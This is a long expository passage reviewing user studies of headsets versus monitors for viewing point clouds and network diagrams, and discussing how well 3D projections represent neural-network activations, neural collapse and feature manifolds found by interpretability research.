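How a headset places people in relation to the data can matter a great deal, as two experiments from Brazil illustrate. *Evaluating Immersive Approaches to Multidimensional Information Visualization*, by Wagner Filho, Freitas and Nedel, describes both, which used votes in the Brazilian Chamber of Deputies. Each politician is a point with one coordinate per vote, several hundred in all, and a projection reduces these to two or three. The resulting cloud therefore resembles a cloud of activations more closely than a map of galaxies does.

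The first experiment had 30 participants and compared a flat plot, a 3D plot on a monitor and a 3D plot in a headset. Headset users flew through the cloud in the direction they were looking, but they perceived the data no more accurately than the others. When a third dimension reduced errors, it did so with or without the headset. Headset users took a long time, and about 40 per cent of them reported marked discomfort.

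The discomfort was simulator sickness, which resembles motion sickness. Someone flying through a virtual cloud sees the points rush past while their inner ear senses that they are sitting still, and this conflict can cause nausea and dizziness. This is a serious problem for a display meant for long periods of analysis. Experiments can understate it, because a participant may put up with half an hour of nausea that an analyst wouldn't accept every day.

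For the second experiment, with 24 participants, the group built a system called VirtualDesk. It shrinks the cloud and places it within arm's reach, above a virtual copy of the user's real desk. The user turns the cloud by grasping it and operates controls by touching the desk. VirtualDesk produced equal or fewer errors on every analytical task than either a 3D plot on a monitor or the earlier flying version. It was significantly slower than the monitor only on tasks that relied heavily on the desk controls, usually by a few seconds. People spent about as long in the headset as they had with flying, but the average sickness score was a seventh of what it had been. Nobody reached the level of discomfort that 40 per cent had reported with flying.

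Several things changed between the two experiments, but the removal of flying is the most likely reason for the drop in sickness, since users no longer saw movement that their bodies didn't feel. They could also turn the cloud easily by grasping it, and they rotated it 5.8 times as much as on the monitor. Wagner Filho and colleagues think this rotation partly explains the users' accuracy. Their explanation fits the finding that turning a cloud reveals hidden shapes.

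The smaller scale should have helped too, because it strengthens stereopsis. For two points separated in depth by a gap g, at a viewing distance d, the difference between the two eyes' views is roughly

(distance between the eyes) × g ÷ d².

If a viewer's eyes are 6.4 centimetres apart, a one-metre gap in depth seen from five metres away produces a difference of about 0.15 degrees between the two eyes' views. Shrinking the whole cloud tenfold and bringing it ten times closer reduces the gap to 10 centimetres and the distance to 50 centimetres. The cloud takes up as much of the view as before, but the difference is now about 1.5 degrees. The same applies to motion parallax, with the distance the head moves in place of the distance between the eyes.

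We can't tell how much each change contributed, because Wagner Filho and colleagues made them all at once. The second experiment also didn't include a flat plot, and a good one might have beaten both 3D displays. Still, it's hard to generalize about how headsets affect performance, since one headset design made many people ill, while people were at least as accurate with another as with a monitor.

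Kraus's comparison of two headset displays supports the same conclusion. Half of the 18 participants liked the cube on the table best, while only three preferred the cube they could stand inside. Nine complained that they lacked an overview from inside the cloud, and people walked about twice as far there as they did around the table. Error rates didn't differ significantly between the two displays, so this is mostly evidence about comfort and convenience. The idea of standing inside the data attracts many people to immersive displays, but so far it looks like one of the less promising ways to use a headset.

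### Looking at points and picking them out

A headset may not help equally with finding a pattern and doing something to it. In *The Hologram in My Hand*, Bach, Sicat and colleagues compared Microsoft's HoloLens, an augmented-reality headset, with a tablet and a desktop monitor. Their 15 participants did four tasks with 10-centimetre point clouds. Headset users could move a cloud by moving a printed card, or fix it in mid-air and walk around it.

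| Task | HoloLens | Desktop |
|---|---|---|
| Say which of two pairs of points is closer together | 12.9 seconds, 13% wrong | 7.8 seconds, 9% wrong |
| Count clusters from three directions | 17.2 seconds, 16% wrong | 9.2 seconds, 16% wrong |
| Select four red points | 19.7 seconds, 1.3 misses | 6.7 seconds, 1.7 misses |
| Place a flat plane through three clusters | 18.6 seconds | 22.2 seconds |

The desktop was much faster on the first three tasks, and the headset gave no significant gain in accuracy on the first two, which mainly involve looking. The counting task favoured flat views, since people had to report the smallest number of clusters visible from three perpendicular directions. The headset was faster only when people had to place the plane, because they could move and tilt it at the same time by holding a card that stood for it, rather than in separate steps with a mouse. The tablet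 was slower and less accurate than the desktop on almost every measure, which Bach and colleagues attribute partly to the mismatch between where people's hands were and where the screen showed them.

The HoloLens was at a disadvantage because its tracking sometimes lagged, its clicker didn't always respond, and all but two participants were new to it, while they knew the desktop well. Six participants came back for four more daily sessions and mostly became faster, but not more accurate. Newer equipment and more practice would probably narrow the gap in speed.

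The headset did better in a recent experiment on galaxies. Keren-Gil, Gain and colleagues (2026), in *Particle Selection in Virtual Reality*, asked 34 people to select 90 marked galaxies from a catalogue of 16,816. In the headset, they swept a ball through the cloud and selected whatever it touched. On the desktop, they clicked on galaxies one at a time or drew a 3D box around a group and adjusted it with handles. The task took an average of 375 seconds in the headset, 23 per cent less than the 488 seconds it took on the desktop. The real gap was probably larger, since 11 people ran out of time on the desktop and only one did in the headset. Users also found the headset much easier and less frustrating.

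Accuracy was similar, at 91.6 per cent in the headset and 93.1 per cent on the desktop. That isn't surprising, because white boxes marked the target galaxies. Participants had to reach them but didn't have to work out which galaxies formed a group, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well people perceive clusters.

The comparison also favoured the headset in two ways. All participants had 15 minutes to practise in the headset, but Keren-Gil and colleagues describe no equivalent session for the desktop. They also call their desktop selection box "a deliberately plain baseline". Better desktop tools can guess which points a user wants from a rough loop drawn around them, and the researchers accept that such a tool might close some of the gap. No participant reported discomfort, but the researchers did not use a questionnaire to measure sickness.

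The strongest evidence that a headset improves perception comes from forestry. O'Keeffe, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Immersive Focus+Context Techniques to Assist in Interpretation of High Density Forest*, showed 24 people laser scans of real forests, in a headset and on a monitor. The tasks included counting trees, finding the tallest one, spotting a split trunk and picking out two identical trees. People answered 70 per cent of the questions correctly in the headset and 64 per cent on the monitor. The headset also cut the average error in counting trees by 44 per cent and the average viewing time from 37 seconds to 32. All three differences were statistically significant.

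This experiment comes close to the fair test that Bowman and colleagues recommend. Participants used the same game controller with both displays, so the headset had no advantage from natural hand movements. The monitor filled about 40 degrees of vision, so the researchers lowered its resolution to 900 by 600 pixels to match the headset's roughly 22 pixels per degree. The headset's remaining advantage probably came from stereopsis and head movement. People in the headset used the controller to turn and shift the cloud less than half as much, presumably because they could also change their view by moving their heads.

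Because the study matched the resolution of the two displays, its result is more useful to a scientist than to someone deciding what to buy. An ordinary office monitor has about twice as many pixels across as the desktop display in the study, and O'Keeffe and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test a sharper display. If Munzner is right that resolution matters more than immersion, an ordinary monitor might have matched or beaten the headset. A mouse might also have suited the desktop better than a game controller.

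Their second experiment took place entirely in a headset, and suggests that what the software shows can matter more than the display. Another 24 people had a minute per patch of forest to find trees with split trunks. In the basic version, they switched between a simplified model of the whole patch and a thinned-out version of the full scan. In three other versions, they moved a virtual torch or lantern that showed nearby trees in full detail and left the rest simplified. They found an average of 2.7 split trees with the basic version and between 6.2 and 6.5 with the others. The thinning put the basic version at a disadvantage, but it was necessary because the hardware couldn't smoothly draw more than about 33 trees in full detail.

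### Does the benefit follow truly three-dimensional data?

Keren-Gil and colleagues offer an explanation of their result that doesn't fit the experiments very well. They say that selecting galaxies is an intrinsically three-dimensional task, which a desktop has to reduce to two dimensions. If so, headsets should help with galaxies and forests but not with votes or activations, whose three coordinates come from a projection. That would be bad news for anyone who wants to explore neural networks in a headset.

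| Experiment | Data | Accuracy in the headset, against 3D on a monitor | Speed in the headset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraus and colleagues | Three-dimensional | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Bach and colleagues | Three-dimensional | No significant difference on distances or clusters | Slower on both |
| Keren-Gil and colleagues | Three-dimensional | No significant difference | Faster |
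| O'Keeffe and colleagues | Three-dimensional | Better | Faster |
| Wagner Filho and colleagues, flying | Projected | No difference | Long completion times |
| Wagner Filho and colleagues, VirtualDesk | Projected | Equal or better | Slightly slower on some tasks |

Three-dimensional data doesn't guarantee a benefit, since Kraus and Bach both used it and found no significant gain in accuracy over a 3D view on a monitor. Keren-Gil and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Liebers and colleagues, in which people divided 3D point clouds into parts by hand faster on a desktop or tablet than in a headset. VirtualDesk did well with projected votes, so a benefit doesn't require data that was three-dimensional to begin with. The method of interaction, the task and the quality of the desktop alternative seem to matter at least as much as where the data came from.

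There is also reason to doubt the explanation as it stands. After a projection such as PCA, each point has three coordinates, just as a galaxy does. If a headset makes it easier to judge the distance between two galaxies, it should help just as much with two projected points in the same positions. The difference is that the distance between the projected points may not mean anything in the original data.

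Wagner Filho's group distinguish errors that arise because the projection misplaces a point from errors that arise because the viewer misjudges where the projection put it. In *Immersive Analytics of Dimensionally-Reduced Data Scatterplots*, an early version of the first experiment with 20 participants, Wagner Filho, Rey and colleagues scored the answers once using only the three coordinates on display and once using all the votes. When people had to find the deputy closest to a given one, the average error on the three-coordinate score was 1.26 with the flat plot, 0.55 with 3D on a monitor and 0.16 in the headset. The difference between the flat plot and the headset was significant, though the flat plot was bound to do badly on this score because it didn't show the third coordinate. When the score used all the votes, the displays no longer differed significantly. Viewers read the projection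 more accurately in the headset, but the projection didn't represent the distances between individual deputies well.

The explanation is therefore partly right, but it combines two separate questions. The value of showing a third coordinate depends on the data and the projection, while whether a headset shows it better than a monitor depends on the task, the software and how people move the cloud. None of these experiments tested this directly, which would require giving people two clouds of similar shape, one from natively three-dimensional data and one from a projection, and showing both in a headset, on a good monitor and in linked flat plots.

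A forest scan may also be easier to make sense of from any angle than a cloud of activations, because people know what a tree looks like. O'Keeffe's results could therefore overstate how much a headset would help people understand a neural network, even if the projection were perfect.

One way to avoid a projection is to show the original dimensions three at a time. *SPLOCIS* (Derksen, Diekel and colleagues, 2026) extends the scatterplot matrix into a cube of 3D scatterplots, one for every combination of three dimensions. The cube starts out invisible to prevent clutter, and users make 3D plots appear by selecting matching plots from flat matrices on two walls and the floor of a virtual room. The 33 people who tried it found it novel and stimulating, and could do standard scatterplot tasks efficiently and accurately. But the study did not test whether they would do better at a desktop. Derksen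 and colleagues cite Kraus's experiment as evidence for immersion, even though the headset displays in that experiment had no significant advantage over its 3D cube on a monitor.

The approach also becomes unwieldy for neural networks. Each plot in SPLOCIS is 30 centimetres wide by default, so a matrix for the digit network's 128 hidden units would be more than 38 metres wide. The software makes each wall more than twice as long as its matrix, so the room would be at least 77 metres across.

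## Tracing connections in network diagrams

In a node-link diagram, unlike in a point cloud, the positions of the dots usually mean little, and the reader's task is to follow lines from one dot to another. Immersive displays have helped more with this task than with judging clusters and distances, partly because depth solves a problem that flat drawings can't avoid.

### Why depth helps with crossing lines

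A flat drawing of a network with n nodes can have at most 3n − 6 links before some of them cross. A three-dimensional drawing has no such limit, because a designer can always place the nodes so that no two straight links cross.

Lines in a 3D diagram still appear to cross, because each eye receives a flat image. But the crossings depend on the viewpoint. When the viewer changes position or turns the diagram, the nearer line shifts across the farther one, which shows where each goes. Stereopsis also helps by showing the two lines at different depths where they seem to meet.

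In 1996, Ware and Franck measured this benefit in *Evaluating Stereo and Motion Cues for Visualizing Information Nets in Three Dimensions*. Eleven people sat at a monitor, wearing glasses that could track the head and give each eye its own image. On each trial, the computer drew a random network with two nodes coloured red, and the participant had to say whether a path of two links joined them. The answer was yes half the time, so guessing would produce errors on about 50 per cent of trials.

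In every display, errors rose roughly in proportion to the number of nodes:

error rate (in per cent) = C × number of nodes.

The constant C depended on the display, and its ratios show how much larger a network people could read at the same error rate.

| Display | C | Nodes at 20% errors | Size relative to the flat view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.369 | 54 | 1 |
| Stereopsis only | 0.232 | 86 | 1.6 |
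| Head tracking only | 0.167 | 120 | 2.2 |
| Both | 0.123 | 163 | 3.0 |

Head tracking contributed more than stereopsis, so Ware and Franck ran another experiment to find out which kinds of motion help. Eleven people viewing networks of 75 nodes made errors on 26 per cent of trials with the flat view and 15.4 per cent with stereopsis alone. With motion alone, the average was 11.4 per cent, whether the network turned by itself, followed the mouse or responded to the head. Motion and stereopsis together reduced errors to 7.5 per cent. A still perspective drawing was not significantly better than the flat view.

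Motion alone therefore achieved about four fifths of the total reduction in errors, and users can produce that motion with a mouse on an ordinary monitor. The difference between motion alone and stereopsis alone was significant in the first experiment but not in this second one.

The flat view was at a disadvantage, though. Ware and Franck placed the nodes at random in a volume and made the flat version by discarding the depth coordinate, without rearranging the nodes to make it readable in 2D. They also suggest that depth perception may have had little to do with their result. Some flat drawings were impossible to read because the lines overlapped so densely, and any motion that separated the lines might have helped, even random jiggling of the nodes in 2D.

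### Ten times larger, or thirty?

Later results were more dramatic. In *Reevaluating Stereo and Motion Cues for Visualizing Graphs in Three Dimensions* (2005), Ware and Mitchell argued that earlier displays had been too coarse, since stereoscopic vision works best on fine detail. They used a very high-resolution stereoscopic display and gave people five seconds to say whether the shortest path between two nodes had two links or three. They published a fuller account as *Visualizing Graphs in Three Dimensions* (2008).

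Unskilled observers viewing a slowly rotating network in stereoscopic 3D made errors on fewer than 10 per cent of trials with 333 nodes. Skilled observers did as well with up to 1,000 nodes. Ware and Mitchell describe this as an order of magnitude better than a 2D display.

The improvement is probably tenfold for most people, since "an order of magnitude" fits 333 nodes against 33. In retelling the result, *Visual Network Analysis in Immersive Environments* (Joos, Fischer and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 138 publications, makes the improvement look thirtyfold. It reports 90 per cent accuracy at 1,000 nodes, against 33 nodes in 2D, but the 1,000-node figure applies only to skilled observers.

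Headset users may not get the full benefit that Ware and Mitchell's observers got from stereopsis if that benefit depended on seeing fine detail. The HTC Vive, which several network studies have used, spreads 1,080 pixels per eye over a field of view of about 110 degrees, or roughly 10 pixels per degree.

### Improving the flat diagram

Ware and Mitchell's flat diagrams used straight lines and were not interactive. *Path Tracing in 2D, 3D, and Physicalized Networks* (McGuffin, Servera and Forest, 2022) tested improved flat diagrams. Software bent the links around obstacles, and in some conditions people could point at a node with a mouse to highlight its links. The 34 participants had to find the length of the shortest path between two nodes, which ranged from one to five links, in networks of 70 nodes and 140 links.

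People still made fewer errors in 3D. McGuffin and colleagues had preregistered this prediction, and the difference was far too large to attribute to chance. Highlighting appeared to help people with the flat diagram, but not enough to match their accuracy in 3D.

All participants wore a headset throughout, even for the flat diagrams, so the results are evidence for 3D layouts but don't show whether headsets work better than monitors. Participants changed their view mostly by turning the network with a handheld controller, and much less by moving their heads. McGuffin and colleagues conclude that turning a 3D network by hand would probably help even without a headset, stereopsis or head tracking.

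The flat diagram still had one disadvantage, because it reused the 3D layout with the depth coordinate removed and some adjustments to stop the labels overlapping. This made the paths less direct. The links on a shortest path added up to 1.51 times the straight-line distance between its ends in 2D, compared with 1.40 times in 3D. A layout designed for 2D from the start might have done better.

### Counting communities

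Greffard, Picarougne and Kuntz (2011), in *Visual Community Detection*, computed separate layouts for 2D and 3D. They asked 35 people to count the communities in a network, which are groups of nodes with many links to each other and few to the rest. They projected the network on a wall as a flat drawing, a 3D drawing without stereopsis, and the same 3D drawing with stereopsis. Viewers could rotate both 3D versions with a mouse.

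When the communities were clearly separate, people counted them most accurately with the flat drawing. They miscounted by an average of 0.10 communities, compared with 0.27 with stereopsis and 0.37 with plain 3D. In the most tangled networks, the average errors were 3.47 with the flat drawing, 2.99 with stereopsis and 3.71 with plain 3D. The advantage of stereopsis over the flat drawing was clearest when a tangled network had more than seven communities. People were always faster with the flat drawing, often nearly twice as fast.

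The 3D drawing without stereopsis could be turned and was still no better than the flat one overall, which counts against the idea that a mouse and a monitor are enough. Perhaps motion is enough for following a single line, while picking out whole groups benefits more from stereopsis. Everyone also did badly. Even with stereopsis, people looking at the most tangled networks were off by about three communities, in networks that had between four and eleven.

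### A headset against a desktop

*A Study of Mental Maps in Immersive Network Visualization* (Kotlarek, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) offers the most direct comparison of whole devices. Twenty people used a headset showing 3D layouts and a 30-inch monitor showing flat ones. The three networks were characters who appear together in *Les Misérables* (77 nodes, 254 links), scientists who have written papers together (379 nodes, 914 links), and the power grid of the western United States (4,941 nodes, 6,594 links).

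In the path task, people selected the nodes on a shortest path between two marked nodes. In the memory task, they had 30 seconds to memorise five highlighted nodes, saw a blank screen for 10 seconds, then had to find the nodes again. In the change task, they studied a network with five nodes missing, then had to identify those five when the full network appeared.

| Task | Accuracy, headset | Accuracy, desktop | Time, headset | Time, desktop |
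|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path | 0.950 | 0.806 | 67.8 s | 49.3 s |
| Memory | 0.923 | 0.951 | 50.7 s | 31.9 s |
| Change | 0.756 | 0.804 | 71.7 s | 58.9 s |

All these differences are statistically significant except accuracy on the change task. The headset was better for tracing paths, but the desktop was better for memory and faster on every task.

For accuracy, a path scored 1 if it was as short as possible, less if it was longer, and 0 if it was broken. The headset's advantage was significant only on the power grid, where the average was 0.893 in the headset and 0.500 on the desktop. The spread of the desktop scores shows that ten people found a shortest path and the other ten marked a broken one. In the flat drawing of the grid, lines often ran through nodes, so it was hard to tell one long link from two short ones meeting at a node.

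Participants also spent 94 seconds on the power grid in the headset, compared with 58 on the desktop, so they may have been more accurate partly because they took more care. They couldn't rotate the network in the headset and had to walk around it, which probably slowed them down.

Kotlarek and colleagues' experiment can't show whether immersion helped beyond the 3D layout itself, because it didn't test a 3D layout on the monitor. Ware and Franck's results suggest that one would have provided much of the benefit. Kotlarek and colleagues argue that immersion did help beyond the layout, because people made more mistakes on the desktop even though they could highlight a node's links there too.

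On the memory task, the desktop had a significant advantage on both larger networks, which runs against the hope that people will remember where things are in a space they have walked through. Wrong choices within a few links of a target earned partial credit, which keeps all the scores high and makes differences look small. Several participants said that the flat drawing gave a better overview and made positions easier to remember. Kraus's surprise test on point clouds suggested the opposite, but it had only about four people per display.

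Seventeen of the 20 participants preferred the headset. They correctly rated the path task as easier with it, but their overall preference would be a poor guide for anyone who needed speed or a good memory of the layout.

### The wider record

Joos and colleagues reviewed 59 papers with user studies and found that immersive displays outperformed non-immersive ones in most comparisons, particularly on tasks about a network's structure. However, most studies that compared 2D with 3D layouts also changed the display, so in much of this literature the effect of the layout can't be separated from the effect of the display.

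The survey also lists contrary results. Fabrikant and colleagues found no significant difference between flat, 3D and stereoscopic displays, and concluded that stereoscopic viewing added too little to justify the extra mental effort. Ablett and colleagues found that people navigated a network faster and with fewer errors on a laptop than with a combination of augmented reality and a high-resolution screen. In a study of cybersecurity teams by Ask and colleagues, augmented reality improved people's awareness of the situation, but they recognised the network's structure better in 2D. Li and Wang found that people were slower and less accurate with phone-based augmented reality than with a flat version, although they found it more exciting. In Stanko and Kriglstein's test of a game that teaches a shortest-path algorithm, the augmented-reality versions were more engaging but less effective for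 understanding.

Four of these five involved augmented reality, so weak equipment may explain some of the failures. The first HoloLens, for example, could draw virtual objects only within a window of about 31 by 17 degrees. Still, the pattern of more excitement and less learning is a concern for anyone who plans to teach with such a display.

The networks in these studies are also small. Among the 46 papers that gave a number of nodes, the median was 120 and the maximum 7,885. Joos and colleagues found that only Ware and Mitchell had investigated how performance changes as networks grow. Four of the 87 applications that Joos and colleagues reviewed draw neural networks in an immersive display, but they list no user study in that area.

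### A neural network has too many links

With 922 nodes, the digit network sounds manageable, since it has fewer than a fifth as many as the power grid. The number of links tells a different story. Each link has two ends, so the average number of links per node is

2 × links ÷ nodes.

For the digit network, that is 2 × 101,632 ÷ 922, or about 220. For the power grid it is 2.7.

| Network | Nodes | Links | Links per node | Links minus nodes |
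|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ware and Franck, largest | 291 | 388 | 2.7 | 97 |
| McGuffin and colleagues | 70 | 140 | 4.0 | 70 |
| *Les Misérables* | 77 | 254 | 6.6 | 177 |
| Scientific co-authors | 379 | 914 | 4.8 | 535 |
| Power grid | 4,941 | 6,594 | 2.7 | 1,653 |
| Greffard and colleagues, a tangled example | 240 | about 4,550 | about 38 | about 4,300 |
| Digit network | 922 | 101,632 | 220 | 100,710 |

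The last column matters because Ware and Mitchell found, in a second experiment, that the number of links minus the number of nodes predicted errors better than the other measures they examined. This may be because connecting all the nodes takes at least one link fewer than there are nodes, and every link beyond that minimum adds a loop, which gives the viewer another wrong path to follow. Half the desktop users failed on the power grid, and the digit network has about 60 times as many of these extra links.

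Greffard's networks come closest in density, but participants did not have to trace paths through them. On networks with eight communities, as tangled as the one in the table, participants miscounted the communities by about two with every type of display.

A 3D layout could still keep all 101,632 links of the digit network from touching, while a flat drawing could include at most 1,840 of them without any crossings. (The limit is 2n − 4 here, stricter than before, because links run only between neighbouring layers.) But a viewer inside the 3D layout would see so many lines that they would hide one another, even if the viewer leaned to one side.

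A more serious problem is that the questions used in the experiments have the same answers for every pixel and digit in the digit network, however it is displayed. Participants had to say whether a path existed, or how long the shortest one was. In the digit network, every input connects to every hidden unit and every hidden unit connects to every output, so any pixel is connected to any digit by 128 paths, and the shortest path always has two links.

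People who want to see all the weights could use a matrix, a grid with one cell per possible link, so no lines cross. The 784 × 128 weights into the hidden layer would fit on a monitor like Kotlarek's, with each weight 3 pixels wide and 12 high. In *Visual Comparison of Networks in VR*, Joos, Jaeger-Honz and colleagues note that matrices are particularly good for dense networks. But in their headset experiment, people compared pairs of networks better with 3D node-link diagrams than with a matrix on a flat board, contrary to the result of a similar 2D experiment. The choice between a matrix and a node-link diagram may therefore depend on the display as well as the network's density.

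### Pruning the diagram until paths mean something

To make a path informative, we first have to remove most of the links. We can do this in the digit network if we fix the input, for example to one image of a 7. Each pixel contributes its brightness times the link's weight to a hidden unit, so a black pixel contributes nothing and we can delete all its links. We can also delete every hidden unit whose activation is zero.

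Suppose that leaves 100 pixels and 50 hidden units, and we care only about the score for 7. The diagram has 151 nodes and 5,050 links, still about 67 links per node. If we keep only the ten hidden units that affect the score most, and the five largest contributions to each, we have 60 links and at most 61 nodes. Each path in this smaller diagram means that a particular part of the image raised or lowered the score through a particular unit. But a diagram this small would be easy to read on paper, and the thousands of small contributions we deleted might add up to something important.

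An attribution graph applies the same idea to a language model. *Circuit Tracing*, published by the AI company Anthropic in 2025, builds one for a single prompt. Because single units are hard to interpret, the researchers first train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the parts of the model that resemble the digit network's hidden layer. At each layer, the transcoder converts the activations into features, only a few of which are active at once, and uses these features to reproduce the outputs of that layer and later ones.

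The researchers then run the prompt and hold two things fixed at the values they took in that run. One is attention, which determines how much each word draws on earlier words, and the other is the scaling that keeps activations within a normal range. With both fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is simply

activation of the first feature × a constant.

Each such effect becomes a link between two nodes. The nodes represent the words or word fragments of the prompt, the active features, and the candidate next words. "Error" nodes represent whatever the transcoder did not reproduce.

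This first graph is far too large to read. To prune it, the researchers estimate each node's direct and indirect influence on the output, then keep just enough of the most influential nodes to account for a chosen share of the total. They prune the links in a similar way. Even so, the graph for one prompt often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links. For example, a graph with 300 nodes and 20,000 links averages about 133 links per node, much closer to the digit network than to the power grid.

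How far to prune depends partly on how much of the model's behaviour the graph should explain. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) search for the subgraph of a given size that best approximates a model's output. They find that a small subgraph, mostly of nodes in early layers, can reproduce the most probable part of the model's predictions. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* (2025) prunes down to single neurons and finds that many are irrelevant even inside components that coarser methods had marked as important. If such methods keep improving, the graphs may become small enough for the path-tracing experiments to apply.

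None of those experiments used an attribution graph, and the survey by Joos and colleagues couldn't have included one, because its search ended in November 2024. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* gives some idea of what reading an attribution graph involves. Its author printed out activations and annotated them by hand for several days, then developed a method that feeds the model related prompts and compares how the features respond. The slow part was working out what the nodes meant, which 3D layouts don't make easier. McGuffin's nodes had two-letter labels, but a feature may need a sentence of description and a set of examples.

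Software can trace paths exactly. Once the graph exists, it can find the strongest route from a word in the prompt to the model's answer and highlight it on any screen. A person is more useful when nobody yet knows which route to look for, but the experiments always told participants which two nodes to connect.

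## What is lost when many dimensions are shown as three

A headset shows each point with three coordinates, while a network's activations often have hundreds or thousands. Nafis, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who work with complex data for *Exploring Collaborative Immersive Visualization & Analytics for High-Dimensional Scientific Data*, and argue that projecting such data onto flat displays constrains spatial reasoning. But a headset adds only one more axis than a flat display. How much the 3D view loses depends on the shape of the data, and can range from almost nothing to almost everything.

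### Hundreds of equal dimensions

The smallest version of GPT-2 produces a list of 768 numbers at each layer for every word or word fragment it reads. The usual measure of how much a projection keeps is its share of the variance, which is the average squared distance of the points from their centre. If d dimensions vary equally and independently, any k perpendicular axes keep

k ÷ d

of the variance. With 768 dimensions, two axes keep 0.26 per cent and three keep 0.39 per cent. The third axis adds half as much again, and the plot still leaves out more than 99.6 per cent.

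The squared distance between two points is the sum of 768 terms, one per dimension, and the viewer sees only three. If the cloud is bell-shaped in every direction, the correlation between squared distances in the plot and in the full space is √(3/768), or about 0.06. Two points that appear to touch in the headset are therefore barely more likely than any other pair to be close in the full space.

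Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, so this is close to a worst case. Researchers estimate the "intrinsic dimension" of a cloud of activations, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which a point's near neighbours spread out. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that it peaks at about 20 to 22 in language models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) finds about 20 to 25 for the paths that activations follow while a model reasons. If activations varied equally in 22 directions, three axes would keep about 14 per cent of the variance. Three straight axes might keep even less of a curved cloud, which can bend through many more dimensions than its small neighbourhoods have.

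A 3D plot can also keep most of the variance and still be a poor picture of the data. Language models often have a few enormous activations that depend little on what the text is about. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten models and found that these outliers can put 70 to 99.9 per cent of a middle layer's variance on the first PCA component. For GPT-2 the figure is 97 per cent. If the other 3 per cent were spread equally over the remaining 767 dimensions, a 3D plot would keep 97.01 per cent of the total variance but only 0.26 per cent of the variance outside the first component. A caption saying that the three axes "explain 97 per cent of the variance" would be true but would give readers almost no useful information.

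Leaving out the first position in the text sometimes fixes the problem. In Llama-3.1-8B, where most of the outliers sit at that position, it reduces the first component's share from 97 per cent to 3 per cent. In Qwen-2.5-7B the share is still 99.7 per cent afterwards, and Delisle and Tan would remove the whole direction instead. Anyone plotting a language model's activations should check for such outliers before interpreting the shape of the cloud.

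### Ten classes at equal distances

Three points can all be the same distance from one another on a flat page, where they form a triangle. Four points need a third dimension and form a tetrahedron. Each further point needs one more dimension, so ten equidistant points need nine. Mathematicians call the shape formed by such points a simplex.

Suppose a network puts the centres of its ten digit classes at the corners of a simplex. The centres vary equally in all nine dimensions, so a plot with two axes keeps two ninths of their variance and a plot with three keeps a third. For a classifier with 1,000 classes, three axes keep 3/999, or 0.3 per cent.

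The lost two thirds of the variance can't be spread evenly over the pairs of classes, because no more than four points can be equidistant in a 3D plot. Some classes must look closer together than others, and which ones depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. If we use the line from the centre of the 4s to the centre of the 9s as one axis, those two centres appear at their true distance. If we choose three axes at right angles to that line, the two centres land on the same spot. Both plots keep exactly a third of the variance, so small irregularities in the data determine which one PCA produces. Walking round the second plot won't separate the 4s from the 9s, because the plot leaves out the direction in which they differ.

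Trained classifiers do approach this arrangement. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three kinds of image classifier on seven datasets, and kept going long after the networks had almost stopped making mistakes on their training images. Four things happened in the last hidden layer, which they call neural collapse:

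- The activations for each class shrank towards a single point, the class average.
- The class averages moved towards the corners of a simplex.
- The weights into each output unit lined up with that class's average.
- The network's decision came down to choosing the nearest class average.

The angle between any two class averages, measured from the centre of all the classes, has a cosine that approaches −1/(C − 1), where C is the number of classes. For ten classes, the angle approaches about 96 degrees. Papyan and colleagues illustrate the process with a 3D picture from a ten-class network, but they draw only three randomly chosen classes. Three equidistant points need only two dimensions, so they fit easily in a 3D picture.

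Not every classifier collapses this way. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows that a network can collapse on its training images without doing so on new ones. *CÆNL* (2026) reviews theoretical work in which some deep networks do better with fewer dimensions than the simplex needs. The digit network from the TensorFlow tutorial probably trains too briefly to collapse, so its 4s may really lie closer to its 9s than to its 1s.

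A viewer can't tell from a 3D plot alone whether two classes are close in the network or only look close because of the projection. Ten class averages have only 45 distances between them, so a short program can calculate them all in the full space and list them in a one-page table.

### When the shape really is low-dimensional

More classes don't always mean more dimensions. Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, studied networks that add numbers modulo 97, which works like a clock with 97 hours, so that 60 + 50 = 13. Neural collapse would put the 97 possible answers in 96 dimensions, but the trained network put them on a circle in two dimensions.

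Tan and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. A simplex separates the answers better, but that advantage stays roughly constant as the number of answers grows. The circle uses simpler weights, and under the usual penalty on large weights, this advantage grows in proportion to the number of answers. With enough answers or a strong enough penalty, the circle's advantage is larger.

Here a flat plot shows nearly everything and a third axis adds nothing. The plot can still be puzzling, because the network may space consecutive numbers several places apart on the circle. If adding 1 moves a number 5/97 of the way round, the order on the circle is 0, 39, 78, 20 and so on. Tan and colleagues relabelled the numbers before plotting them, which takes some knowledge of what the network is doing.

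Large language models also contain low-dimensional curves and surfaces, which researchers call feature manifolds. The best-studied example comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives the text as numbered word fragments, without an image of the page, so it has to keep count of the characters in the line.

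The researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the 150 averages, which lie in order along a single curve. Six components are needed to capture 95 per cent of the variance. The curve looks like a helix in the first three components and has a more complicated twist in the next three. Someone standing inside a 3D plot of the first three could follow the count from 1 to 150 along the helix, but would miss the twist in the other three.

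The extra dimensions are useful to the model. A straight line holding all the counts would have to be very long or leave very small gaps between neighbouring counts, and giving each count its own direction would use up 150 dimensions. A curve that winds through six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable without taking much space. The model can also rotate the curve for the current count until it lines up with a similar curve for the width of the line of text, which is how it detects that the end of the line is near.

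Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the curve. When they deleted the six-dimensional space, the model became much worse at predicting line breaks, but its performance on other words hardly changed. When they replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count, they could change whether the model broke the line.

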